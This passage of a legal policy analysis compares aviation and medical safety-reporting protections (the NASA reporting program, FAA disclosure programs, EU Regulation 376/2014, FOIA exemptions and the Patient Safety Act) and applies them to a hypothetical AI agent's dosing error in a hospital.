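At first the reports went to the FAA itself, and the program got little support. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People in aviation who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. Most aviation organizations opposed the new program too.

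The FAA then brought in NASA as an "honest broker". NASA had been studying human error in flight and had no power to fine or suspend a pilot. The main associations of pilots and controllers agreed to recommend the program after some changes, including removing airlines' names and aircraft models from the database.

NASA staff first screen each report for crimes and accidents. They forward reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, and send both to the FAA, all with the name attached. A pilot who describes an accident on the form therefore gets no protection. For other reports, an analyst may call the author for details. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the author's name, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes other identifying details from the report. The pilot can use the strip to prove that the report was filed on time.

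This protects the author in a way a legal promise alone can't. Section 91.25 binds only the FAA, but NASA couldn't give the name to a prosecutor or plaintiff who demanded it, because NASA would no longer have it. The FAA states that nobody has breached the program's confidentiality under NASA's management.

### How the offer shrank

The program began by offering nearly full immunity from enforcement. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), one timely report by anyone involved protected everyone involved. The FAA wanted people to report without worrying that they would get a colleague punished, but the rule also meant a pilot could escape discipline because someone else had filed a report.

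In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced a plan to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", because the FAA believed it could not enforce its rules properly with the immunity in place. According to Eisenbraun, the plan met immediate hostility, and Bond compromised with the aviation groups and the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the agency. The resulting terms are largely still in force. The table compares the 1975 circular with its replacements of 1976, 1979, 1985, 2011 and 2021.

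| Year | Who receives reports | Whom a report protects | Deadline | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | FAA | Everyone involved | 5 days | No discipline, except for accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| 1976 | NASA | Everyone involved | 5 days, or notice in 5 and a full report in 15 | FAA may punish recklessness, gross negligence or willful misconduct only on independent evidence |
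| 1979 | NASA | The person who files | 10 days | FAA may record a violation; it must be inadvertent, and the person's first since the program began |
| 1985 | NASA | The person who files | 10 days | Only violations in the previous five years count against the person |
| 2011 | NASA | The person who files | 10 days from when the person knew or should have known | Helps people who discover a mistake late |
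| 2021 | NASA | The person who files | As in 2011 | Adds a statement that the circular lacks the force of law |

As the law firm Shackelford noted at the time, the 2011 change mattered most to mechanics, because their errors may be discovered long after they finish the work. AI developers would need the same flexibility, since a fault in a model can go unnoticed for months after release.

### Reporting through the employer, and reporting by the employer

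Unlike the NASA program, two other FAA programs involve the employer. The two differ in who decides whether a report qualifies for protection.

In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the kind of program at issue in the Cali and Lexington lawsuits, the joint committee decides whether to accept a report. If it accepts the report by consensus, the FAA will generally take no action against the employee, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. If the members cannot agree, the FAA's representative decides. The committee can accept a report even when the FAA already knows about the event, but not one that involves a crime, drugs or alcohol, falsification, or intentional disregard for safety. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) describes a separate FAA order that limits public disclosure of the reports.

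Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, a company reports its own violation and the FAA alone decides whether to accept the report. The company must report the violation before the FAA learns of it, stop it immediately and agree to a thorough fix. In return, the FAA sends a letter of correction instead of seeking a civil penalty, but it can reopen the case if the company does not complete the fix.

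A company's disclosure can expose its own employees to penalties. In October 2004 Ryan Moshea, a cargo pilot for Key Lime Air, twice had trouble lowering a plane's landing gear. Mechanics blamed the cold, and Moshea did not enter the problem in the maintenance log, although the rules required it. Then another pilot had the same trouble and the ground crew found damage. Key Lime disclosed all this to the FAA, including the missing log entries. The FAA imposed no penalty on the company or on several of its other employees, but it suspended Moshea for 60 days.

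The disclosure program covers an individual employee only if the company's faulty practices caused the employee's mistake, the employee told the employer immediately, and the employer immediately reported both failings to the FAA. Moshea wanted to argue that he qualified, but the NTSB refused to hear the argument on the ground that a policy of imposing no sanctions was not "related to sanctions". In *Moshea v. National Transportation Safety Board*, Judge Kavanaugh (2009) called that unreasonable and sent the case back without deciding whether Moshea met the conditions.

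Stephen Prentice, an aviation lawyer, advises employees to seek protection under both the company program and NASA's. In AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009), he says an employee covered by a company's disclosure will probably have no violation on file at the FAA, but a pilot who relies on the NASA waiver may have one. He acknowledges that lawyers dispute the point about the NASA waiver.

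### The Southwest Airlines affair

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA supervisor overseeing the airline's maintenance accepted the disclosure. Southwest then kept flying the planes for several days while it caught up on the inspections, although the program required it to stop the violation at once. Two FAA inspectors who had objected testified to Congress in April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and the airline later settled for $7.5 million.

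Prentice explains Southwest's loss of immunity differently. A company has to disclose a violation before the FAA learns of it, and in his account the whistleblowers, who worked for the FAA, had already told the agency. Under either explanation, Southwest failed to meet a condition of the program, yet the supervisor had accepted its disclosure.

The case shows a weakness in letting one office both supervise a company and decide whether to waive its penalties. Officials who work closely with an airline may accept a disclosure too readily, and outsiders have little chance to notice. An ASAP committee involves more people in the decision, though they can share an interest in leniency. An AI law could require a second official, from outside the supervising office, to review each acceptance, and it could state plainly that disclosing a violation never permits it to continue.

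The rule against late disclosure causes a different problem. It gives a company a reason to report quickly, but it also makes protection depend on reporting before anyone else does, and the company may not know that someone else is reporting. If the nurse in the hypothetical case told the regulator about the tenfold dose that same night, a developer that reported the next morning would not be the first to report.

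### Europe's statutory version

The European Union put its protections into legislation, Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015 and which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The regulation requires people who work in aviation to report certain kinds of events, normally within 72 hours, and provides for voluntary reports of others. It protects both kinds of report, so lawmakers evidently thought that people need protection even when the law compels them to report.

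Member states may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they learn of only because someone reported it. If they bring disciplinary or administrative proceedings on other evidence, they may not use the report against its author or anyone it mentions. Employers also may not penalize staff because of a report, which goes further than section 91.25.

These protections have two exceptions, willful misconduct and what is in effect gross negligence. The regulation describes the second as a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. This exception applies only if the conduct caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. Protection therefore depends on how badly someone behaved, rather than on whether they made a choice, as in *Ferguson*. This approach would suit the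 March decision better, because a team can make a deliberate choice that turns out to be wrong without being grossly negligent.

The European rule is less generous than the American one when the regulator has independent proof of a violation. The NASA waiver still removes the penalty in that case, which gives people a reason to report events that others have already seen. The European bar on proceedings would not have covered Boeta, because an inspection uncovered his violation. The authorities could have punished him on the inspectors' evidence, as long as they did not use his report. The European regulation also leaves national criminal law in place, so protection from prosecutors requires separate rules.

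### A policy or a right

An agency can improve a policy without new legislation. In 1985 the FAA shortened the period for which old violations count, and in 2011 it relaxed the filing deadline, both by issuing new circulars. But an agency can also withdraw a policy this way, as Bond nearly did before political pressure, rather than a court, stopped him. Even NASA's role depends on agreements with the FAA that are renewed every five years, according to a NASA presentation (2021).

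It is uncertain how far a pilot could legally enforce the FAA's promise to waive penalties. Kavanaugh relied on a statute that bound the NTSB to follow the FAA's published guidance on sanctions. He doubted that the FAA could declare such guidance non-binding, but he left the question open. Congress removed the wording he relied on when it passed the Pilot's Bill of Rights in 2012. The NTSB and the courts have continued to apply the waiver, as Boeta's case shows, but a new AI agency would not have decades of precedent supporting its promises.

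A regulation is more secure than a policy because an agency normally has to give public notice and consider comments before repealing a regulation. The FAA used regulations for section 91.25 and again for the flight data that airlines collect from their planes. Under the second rule, according to a Department of Transportation summary, the FAA will not use data from approved programs against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A statute is more secure still, because the agency cannot repeal it. Denmark wrote immunity for aviation reporters into its law in 2001, and reports increased afterward. In 2018 the US Congress took a smaller step by requiring the FAA to presume that an employee's ASAP report qualifies for acceptance.

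For AI, it is probably best to put the ban on using reports, the waiver and its exceptions in the statute, and to let the agency set the forms and lengthen the deadlines. Boeta filed his report in 2011 and was still in court over the promised protection in 2018. An engineer would need to know that the terms in force on the day of the report will still apply when the case is decided.

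## Keeping reports out of freedom-of-information requests

A regulator that waives a penalty still has the report in its files, and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask for a copy without giving a reason. The agency must release the record unless one of nine exemptions covers it. Even then, it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

Two exemptions matter most for safety reports. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government. Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute protects. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case volunteers the engineer's two pages to a federal agency, and a journalist later requests them. If no statute protects AI safety reports, the agency has to work through four questions under Exemption 4:

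1. Is the information commercial or financial, and did it come from outside the government?
2. Does the company keep it private, and did the agency promise to do the same?
3. Would release foreseeably harm an interest that the exemption protects?
4. Which parts can the agency release anyway?

### Confidential business information

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run American nuclear plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. The Institute collected candid comments from plant workers and turned them into reports. It gave these to its members and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC not share them with anyone else without the Institute's consent. In 1984 an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under FOIA.

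The NRC refused, and the dispute lasted until 1992. Under the 1974 *National Parks* ruling, commercial information counted as confidential only if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future, or would substantially harm the provider's competitive position. The NRC had trouble showing the first, because it could order plant operators to hand over the reports. In 1991 a panel of the D.C. Circuit wanted testimony from working-level employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk.

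The full court then made that testimony unnecessary in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). It held by seven votes to four that commercial information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. Judge Buckley called it "a matter of common sense" that the government would lose its sources if it broke such confidences. The court kept the stricter 1974 test for information that companies have to submit.

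The advocacy group warned that agencies and companies could now conspire to keep information from the public. It alleged that the NRC had planned to make far more reporting compulsory until the Institute offered a voluntary system. The D.C. Circuit answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, objected that a company could now make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to show that it customarily does so.

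The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps every year. Stores kept those figures private, and the government had long promised to keep them private too. The lower courts ordered the figures released because the harm to competition would not be substantial. The Supreme Court reversed, giving "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It saw no good reason to define the word differently for voluntary and compulsory submissions. A developer required to report an AI incident can therefore try to use Exemption 4 too.

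A company that submits a report still can't be sure it will be withheld. The Supreme Court did not decide whether private information loses its protection when an agency hasn't promised confidentiality, because the government had made that promise to the stores. A developer should therefore get the promise in writing before it sends anything. The information must also be commercial or financial. The nuclear reports met that condition, but an engineer's report of a personal mistake, made without the employer's involvement, might not.

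The agency may also choose not to keep defending the withholding in court. The Department of Agriculture lost the food-stamp case at trial and did not appeal, so a grocers' trade association had to join the lawsuit and appeal instead. Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. However, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to release much business information unless another law authorizes the release.

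The third question, about foreseeable harm, began as a Justice Department policy in 1993. A later attorney general dropped it, and Attorney General Holder reinstated it in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) explains that the department would defend an agency's refusal to release records only if the agency reasonably foresaw harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibited release. Congress wrote essentially the same test into FOIA in 2016, so requesters can now enforce it in court.

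How much the test adds to Exemption 4 depends on which interest the exemption protects. If it protects secrecy itself, any release harms that interest. But the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022) that the exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests. Under that reading, the agency has to explain how release would hurt the company's business, which restores part of the showing that the Supreme Court removed in 2019. Details of the agent's design might well help a competitor, but the admission about the March test would mostly embarrass the developer, which may not be enough to justify withholding it.

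### Information that another statute protects

Congress can avoid most of these questions by passing a statute that qualifies under Exemption 3. The leading early case on what qualifies also concerned aviation safety. In 1970, researchers associated with the Center for the Study of Responsive Law, which Ralph Nader had founded, asked the FAA for its analyses of how well airlines operated and maintained their planes. The airlines' trade association opposed release, arguing that secrecy encouraged managers to be open with inspectors. The FAA refused the request under a 1958 statute that let it withhold information if it judged that disclosure would hurt the objecting party and that the public interest did not require disclosure.

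The appeals court thought such broad discretion could not be a specific exemption. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration v. Robertson* (1975). A House committee had counted nearly 100 statutes that restricted access to government records and stated that FOIA would not modify them. The Court would not assume Congress had repealed those statutes without saying so.

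Congress responded in 1976 by narrowing Exemption 3. A statute now qualifies only if it leaves the agency no discretion over withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of material. A general public-interest standard, like the one in the 1958 statute, is no longer enough.

By 2009 the number of exemptions had grown, and the Congressional Research Service reports widespread concern that agencies would withhold information they ought to share. Congress added a requirement that year. To qualify under Exemption 3, any statute enacted after October 28, 2009 must specifically cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains the exemption. A Department of Justice guide gives the example of *Long v. ICE* (2015), in which a federal court did not let the immigration authorities rely on a 2014 information-security law because it lacked the citation. Even an explicit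 promise of confidentiality in an AI law would fail for the same reason if the law did not cite 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3).

Congress also did not apply the foreseeable-harm test to Exemption 3. A judge generally decides only whether the other statute qualifies and whether it covers the record.

### How aviation protects voluntary reports

The main aviation statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, dates from 1996, and the FAA put it into effect through a regulation called Part 193. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), which introduced the regulation, explains why it was needed. Airlines were analyzing flight-recorder data to spot dangerous trends. They let FAA staff inspect the data but not take it away, because the public could use a FOIA request to obtain data the FAA held.

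The statute forbids the FAA to disclose safety or security information provided voluntarily if the agency finds that disclosure is likely to discourage people from providing that type of information. The FAA must also find that the information helps its safety or security work and that withholding it is consistent with that work.

Protection under Part 193 begins when the FAA designates a program. Normally the agency publishes a proposed order, takes public comments and makes its findings before the reports arrive, so that people know the terms in advance. If it needs information urgently, it can skip the public notice and protect a particular submission, usually for up to 60 days. If it later withdraws a designation, anything people submitted before then stays protected. That rule would reassure an engineer who worries that the agency might change its policy after receiving a report.

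Once the FAA has designated a program, the agency refuses FOIA requests for information submitted through that program. The protection does not cover the same facts when they come from another source. If an air traffic controller separately tells the FAA about a pilot's error, the agency may have to release the controller's account even though it withholds the pilot's. The protection also does not cover information that a company submits to comply with a regulation, even if the regulation offers several ways to comply.

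Part 193 lets the FAA disclose protected information in four situations:

- to explain a change in rules or policy, using summaries that identify nobody
- to correct a condition that compromises safety or security and that nobody has yet corrected
- to carry out a criminal investigation or prosecution
- to comply with the law on threats to civil aviation

The order for a particular program can add more exceptions, which may be broad. In August 2025 the FAA proposed to protect hazard reports that airlines, manufacturers and unions submit to a shared registry. Its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would withdraw protection from information that involves reckless conduct, knowing violations, or a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". That last phrase could cover many honest accounts of a mistake.

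A second statute, 49 U.S.C. 44735, needs no designation. Congress passed it in 2012 and included the required citation to Exemption 3. It bars the FAA from publicly releasing reports from several named programs, including the Aviation Safety Action Program and the flight-data program. In 2024 Congress extended the ban to material for safety management systems, the processes by which companies find and control their own hazards. The extension applies even when a regulation requires a company to have such a system, so the statute can protect reports that are not purely voluntary. The ban does not cover a report once someone has removed everything likely to identify who submitted it.

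Congress also amended section 40123 in 2024, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*. The amendment added a reference to Exemption 3 and extended the ban on disclosure to any "third party" that gets information from the FAA. Congress gave the agency 180 days to review and update Part 193. In June 2026, the central section, *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, still had its 2001 wording in the government's online eCFR.

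### Lawsuits and state records laws

A statute that qualifies under Exemption 3 does not block discovery unless it also creates a privilege.

In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a FOIA request and a discovery request from two local governments that had challenged their 1980 census counts. Essex County, New Jersey, used FOIA to ask for the Census Bureau's address list, and Denver sought address data through discovery. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Major Supreme Court FOIA Cases* summarizes the FOIA ruling, which held that the census law qualified under Exemption 3. The Court rejected Denver's request separately, concluding that the law's wording created a privilege because it forbade the Bureau to use the data for anything but statistics or to let outsiders examine individual returns.

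The aviation provisions are weaker against a plaintiff. Section 40123 does not mention lawsuits, and Judge Forester relied on Part 193 when he ordered disclosure in the Lexington case. If the FAA receives a subpoena for a protected report, it contacts the person who submitted it. Unless the FAA and that person both agree to release the report, the FAA withholds it until a court orders otherwise. Four years after Forester's ruling, Congress passed section 44735, but it bars disclosure only "to the public", so other judges could still use his distinction between the public and a plaintiff's lawyer.

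A law that binds only the agency also leaves the company's own copy unprotected. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the census law protected reports held by the government but not the copies companies kept. Congress changed the law the next year to protect those copies. Without similar wording in an AI statute, the dead patient's family could demand the engineer's two pages directly from the developer.

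State records laws create another gap. FOIA applies only to federal agencies, and each state has its own law on access to government records. Part 193 defines an agency as a federal authority, and section 44735 binds only the FAA and other federal agencies that receive its information. If a federal AI agency shared the engineer's report with a state health department, the journalist could request it under the state's records law, and FOIA's exemptions would not apply.

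The 2024 ban on disclosure by third parties may narrow this gap in aviation, but it does not mention the states. Courts are reluctant to find that Congress has overridden state law unless it did so clearly. A federal AI law should therefore expressly bar disclosure under state and local records laws, as some cybersecurity statutes do. California has exempted AI incident reports from its records act, but another state that holds a copy might still release it.

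### What secrecy can hide

The FAA received about 34 comments on Part 193, including some from newspapers, open-government groups, airlines and unions. Some argued that the public needs to see how the regulator responds to hazards, as well as what companies did wrong. The papers in *Robertson*, for example, were the FAA's own assessments of airlines. In the Southwest affair, an FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying planes that had missed their inspections, and two inspectors had to testify before Congress about it.

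One commenter asked the FAA to allow the release of information showing what it had already done to correct a hazard. The FAA refused, saying there was probably no safety need to release protected information once someone had fixed the problem. But the same information could show that the agency had known about the problem for a year. Secrecy meant to encourage companies to report can therefore also protect officials who were slow to act.

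Other critics doubted that people needed secrecy to report problems. *FAA Information Must Remain Public* (1999), a letter opposing the rule, pointed out that mechanics and others had reported service difficulties for at least forty years without fear of disclosure. That experience is only partly relevant, because FAA rules require airlines to file many of those reports, and mechanics seldom incriminate themselves by reporting a worn part. The airlines' refusal to hand over flight data is more direct evidence that secrecy matters, though an airline that wants secrecy has a reason to withhold data until it gets it.

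Some commenters also wanted the FAA to require reporting. The agency replied that companies tend to report only what a rule requires.

The main compromise is to publish summaries. Without naming airlines, a chart could show how often different ones found the same maintenance fault, so the public could judge whether a new rule made sense. But the FAA did not promise summaries for every program, because it expected some companies to object even to summaries. Summaries also work better for hazards that many companies share than for one official's neglect of one company.

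An AI agency could partly meet that objection by publishing figures about its own work, such as how many reports it received, how long it took to act on them, and how many hazards remained uncorrected. Those figures need not identify any company. Incident summaries would need more care than in aviation, because few companies train frontier models. Mentioning an agent that prepares medication orders in hospitals might identify the developer to anyone in the industry.

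### The engineer's report under each rule

Suppose the journalist's request arrives after the patient's death. The developer submitted the report voluntarily under a written promise of confidentiality and has shown it to only a few employees. The table compares the agency's position under existing FOIA law with its position under a hypothetical AI statute that is modeled on section 40123 and includes the required citation to Exemption 3.

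| Issue | No exemption statute | AI statute modeled on section 40123 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for withholding | Exemption 4, if the report is commercial and the developer keeps it private | Exemption 3, if the agency had designated the reporting program |
| Proof of harm | The agency must explain what harm it foresees from this release | The agency made a general finding when it designated the program |
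| Details of the agent's design | Probably withheld, since competitors could use them | Withheld |
| The sentence about the March test | Uncertain; the agency might have to release it and black out the rest | Withheld, unless an exception applies |
| The hospital's own account of the night | Needs a separate analysis | Not protected unless the hospital also used the program |
| A fault that persists at other hospitals | The agency can warn them, but may have to avoid trade secrets | The agency may disclose what is needed to correct the fault |
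| A discovery request from the family | Not blocked | Not blocked, unless the statute also creates a privilege |

The statute makes the most difference to the March sentence, so its exceptions need careful drafting. If the agency copied the FAA's 2025 proposal, it could decide that releasing the agent after a failed test showed a lack of judgment, and the sentence would lose its protection. Limiting the exceptions to crimes and deliberate falsification would still let the agency expose serious misconduct, and would protect reports of poor decisions, which other developers need to learn about.

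Section 40123's wording covers only voluntary reports, so it would no longer cover the engineer's account if a later federal law made developers report near misses to the same agency. Congress could avoid this by protecting the narrative part of a mandatory report while leaving basic facts, such as the date and the type of harm, open to the public.

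## How the US patient-safety privilege works

Safety reports have stronger legal protection in medicine than in aviation. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 (the Patient Safety Act) exempts hospitals' safety reports from FOIA requests and also keeps them out of state and federal discovery, trials and disciplinary hearings. Congress passed it because the older protections for doctors' reviews of each other's work varied by state and often failed in federal court.

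### State peer-review laws

Every state has some form of medical peer-review privilege, according to *Peer Review Privilege in Federal Courts* (Presnell on Privileges, 2025). The usual argument for the privilege is that it encourages candor, because a doctor who criticizes a colleague may lose a friend, lose referrals or face a defamation suit.

State laws differ in what they cover. Georgia's supreme court reads the state's statute as "an absolute embargo" on the use of review committees' records in civil litigation. North Carolina protects a committee's proceedings, the records it produces and the materials it considers, but only in civil actions against a hospital. Virginia protects communications to a committee, except oral statements about a specific incident made within 24 hours of it, as Kaufman & Canoles' *The Peer Review Privilege for Office-Based Physician Practices (Part 1)* explains.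 If the nurse in the hypothetical case worked in Virginia and telephoned the quality committee that night, the call would probably not be privileged.

Hospitals also worried about sharing reports with each other, because doing so risked waiving the privilege. But patterns in rare errors only show up when many hospitals pool their reports.

### Why federal courts refused the privilege

In 1994 Ashutosh Virmani, an obstetrician-gynecologist in North Carolina, accidentally punctured a patient's artery during surgery. Reviewers later examined 102 of his cases and found problems in 24, and the hospital ended his right to practice there. Virmani sued in federal court, alleging that the hospital disciplined non-Indian doctors less harshly, and asked for twenty years of peer-review records to prove it.

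In *Virmani v. Novant Health Incorporated* (2001), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that North Carolina law would have protected the peer-review records. But because Virmani had brought a federal discrimination claim, federal privilege law governed the whole case, including his state claims. The court declined to recognize a federal peer-review privilege. It reasoned that Virmani could show unequal treatment only by comparing his review with those of other doctors, and that state legislatures had malpractice suits in mind when they chose to protect candor in peer review at the expense of evidence.

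Georgia's "absolute embargo" on peer-review records also failed to shield them from discovery in federal court. In *Russell E. Adkins, M.D. v. Arthur P. Christie* (2007), a Black surgeon said a Georgia hospital had used peer review to discriminate against him. The trial judge had given him descriptions of other doctors' incidents instead of the documents. The Eleventh Circuit ruled that he could seek the files themselves, including those from outside his department, because some of the rules he had allegedly broken applied to the whole hospital. It suggested protective orders and private inspection by the judge to limit the loss of confidentiality.

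In both cases, the alleged wrong was the review itself. The Fourth Circuit noted that a malpractice plaintiff needs the committee's papers much less, because the question is how the doctor treated the patient. Some federal courts have still refused to accept the privilege in suits over injuries. The court in *Napier et al v. Florida Department of Correction* ordered disclosure of a mortality review, quoting a 2005 Ninth Circuit ruling that federal law recognizes no peer-review privilege in a case about a prisoner's death.

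### The 1986 Act

Congress had already tried to encourage peer review with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. Congress found that the threat of damages, especially triple damages under antitrust law, discouraged doctors from serving as reviewers. The Act therefore gave immunity from damages, except in civil rights claims, to people who take part in reviews that meet certain standards. It did not create a general privilege for the records.

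Some courts treated that omission as equivalent to rejecting a privilege, according to The Federal Lawyer (2013), and the District of Delaware's *Kd Ex Rel. Dieffenbach v. United States* (2010) recounted that courts had found federal policy "hostile" to one. The Fourth Circuit, however, could not say that Congress had considered and rejected a privilege, though it pointed out that Congress had created one for military and veterans' hospitals and so knew how to do it. After 1986, reviewers therefore had some protection against paying damages, but much less assurance that their reviews would stay out of federal lawsuits.

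### Three routes to protection

The 2005 Act relies on patient safety organizations, which collect reports from several hospitals or other providers, analyze them and send back advice. The health department (HHS) lists these organizations for three years at a time. The department's Patient Safety Rule, in eCFR's *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008), bars health insurers from becoming one. It also bars regulators, accrediting bodies and operators of compulsory reporting systems, although a separate unit of one of these three may qualify under restrictions. As at NASA, most of the people who receive the reports therefore cannot punish anyone.

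A provider gathers its material in a "patient safety evaluation system", the Act's term for the process of collecting, managing and analyzing information meant for such an organization. The U.S. Code, at 42 U.S.C. 299b-21, calls the protected material patient safety work product. Data, reports, analyses and even spoken statements can qualify in any of three ways:

1. A provider assembles or develops the material for reporting to a patient safety organization, and does report it.
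2. A patient safety organization develops the material for its own safety work.
3. The material contains the deliberations or analysis of an evaluation system, or reveals that someone reported through one.

Material that qualifies through reporting, or through a patient safety organization's own work, must also be capable of improving safety, quality or health outcomes.

A literal reading of the Act would leave a hospital's report unprotected until the patient safety organization received it. HHS worried that hospitals would rush to send everything, so its rule protects a report as soon as the hospital documents that the report has entered the evaluation system and records the date. The hospital should enter only what it intends to report.

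The Act's privilege does not cover medical records, billing and discharge information, or other original patient or provider records. It also does not cover anything that a provider collects, maintains or develops separately from the evaluation system. Sending a copy of such a record to a patient safety organization does not make the record privileged. Otherwise, a hospital could withhold a patient's chart from the patient's lawyer by sending the organization a copy.

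A hospital can remove an item from the evaluation system only before reporting it, and must document the removal and the date. The item then loses its protection, and the hospital can use it for something else, such as a state filing.

### Privilege and confidentiality

Patient safety work product has two kinds of protection under 42 U.S.C. 299b-22. One is a privilege, which blocks subpoenas, discovery, requests under FOIA and similar state laws, and use as evidence in civil, criminal, administrative and professional disciplinary proceedings. The privilege applies "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". The aviation statutes lack this kind of language.

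Confidentiality also binds those who hold the material. A hospital cannot disclose identifiable work product as freely as a company can waive its attorney-client privilege. Unless another exception applies, the hospital needs written consent from every provider the document identifies, including individual doctors and nurses.

Congress also provided that sharing work product under one of the Act's exceptions does not waive its privilege or confidentiality, even in the recipient's hands. The department's rule extends this protection to leaks, so a careless or malicious disclosure does not make a document available to plaintiffs.

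The exception for criminal proceedings is narrow. A judge must first review the information in private and find that it contains evidence of a criminal act, is material to the proceeding, and is not reasonably available from any other source. Information released this way is no longer confidential, but it remains privileged, so a plaintiff cannot demand it merely because a prosecutor used it.

Another exception lets a hospital give material to the police if it reasonably believes that a crime occurred and that the police need the material. This exception lifts confidentiality but not the privilege, so the document would still have to pass the judge's inspection before a prosecutor could use it in court.

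Hospitals may also share work product for patient safety activities and approved research. They may share it with their lawyers, accountants and accrediting bodies, and with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it concerns products the agency regulates. A patient safety organization can publish material that identifies no provider, patient or reporter, but the published material loses both protections.

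Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product in breach of the Act faces a civil penalty for each disclosure. Congress set the maximum at $10,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $15,846, according to eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*. That is a small sum for a large hospital but a significant one for a nurse or a clerk.

The Act protects staff from their employer less completely. A provider may not dismiss someone, fail to promote them or give them a bad credentialing evaluation because they reported in good faith, and a court can order reinstatement and back pay. But the ban doesn't cover punishment for the error itself. The rule also defines disclosure mainly as release to a legally separate person or body, so a hospital's managers can generally read its own reports without this counting as disclosure.

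### One dosing error in the system

In the hypothetical case, the nurse who catches the tenfold dose corrects the order in the patient's chart and enters an incident report in the hospital's evaluation system before the end of the shift. Over the next week, the hospital's safety staff interview the nurse and the pharmacist and write a root cause analysis, an account of the error's underlying causes. The hospital sends the report and the analysis to its patient safety organization, which finds similar cases at two other hospitals and writes back with advice.

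The table shows how the Act and the department's guidance apply to the resulting documents, assuming no other law requires the hospital to keep the incident report.

| Document | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's chart, with the corrected order | No | It is a medical record |
| The agent's log of orders | Probably not | It exists separately from the evaluation system |
| The night's staff schedule | No | The hospital made it to run the ward |
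| A new list of who was present, made for the patient safety organization | Yes | The hospital developed it for reporting |
| The nurse's incident report | Yes, from the documented date of entry | The hospital collected it for reporting |
| Interview notes for the safety staff | Yes | They belong to the evaluation system's analysis |
| A witness statement for the claims office | No | Its purpose is managing liability |
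| The root cause analysis | Yes | It is analysis within the evaluation system |
| The patient safety organization's advice | Yes | The organization developed it for safety work |
| The engineer's two-page report | No | The developer is not a health care provider |

The Texas Hospital Association's *PSO Legal Webinar Slide Deck* (2024) makes the same distinction between safety work and claims management. Two identically worded witness statements can therefore have different legal status, depending on why the hospital took them.

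As in *Upjohn*, a plaintiff can still obtain the facts. The nurse can testify about the dose on the screen, and the chart records it.

The engineer's report stays unprotected even if the developer gives it to the hospital and the hospital forwards it, because it existed separately. But if the hospital hires the developer to help with its safety analysis, it can share the root cause analysis with the developer, and the developer's copy stays privileged. Sharing the analysis helps the developer fix the agent, but the privilege could hurt the family of the patient who dies eight months later, because the analysis might be their best proof that someone had warned the developer.

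### Records that other laws require

Documents that serve both a patient safety organization and a regulator are the hardest to classify. By November 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia had systems for reporting adverse events in health care. Delaware requires certain facilities to report within 48 business hours and keep the reports for at least five years. Kentucky requires hospitals to keep incident investigation reports. Some hospitals put such records in their evaluation systems and refused to show them to anyone.

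HHS responded with guidance, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), which described two abuses. Some providers kept records that the state required only in the evaluation system, then claimed both that they had met the requirement and that the state could not see the records. Others put a copy in the system, destroyed the original and claimed that the copy was privileged.

The guidance holds that providers must meet outside obligations with unprotected information. It works through a form that federal or state law requires a hospital to keep:

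- If the hospital keeps the form only outside the evaluation system, the form has no protection.
- If the hospital keeps the original outside and puts a copy inside for reporting, the copy can be privileged. It loses that status if the original disappears while the duty to keep it lasts and no other copy exists outside.
- If the hospital keeps the only original inside, the form has no protection, and the hospital is misusing the system.
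- If the hospital keeps the form outside and analyzes information from it inside, the analysis is privileged, including the extracts.

According to a footnote, the privilege can depend on whether a reporting law requires a hospital to keep a report or only to submit it. If the law requires only submission, the hospital's duty ends once it submits the report. A form that the hospital later collects in its evaluation system and reports to a patient safety organization can then be privileged.

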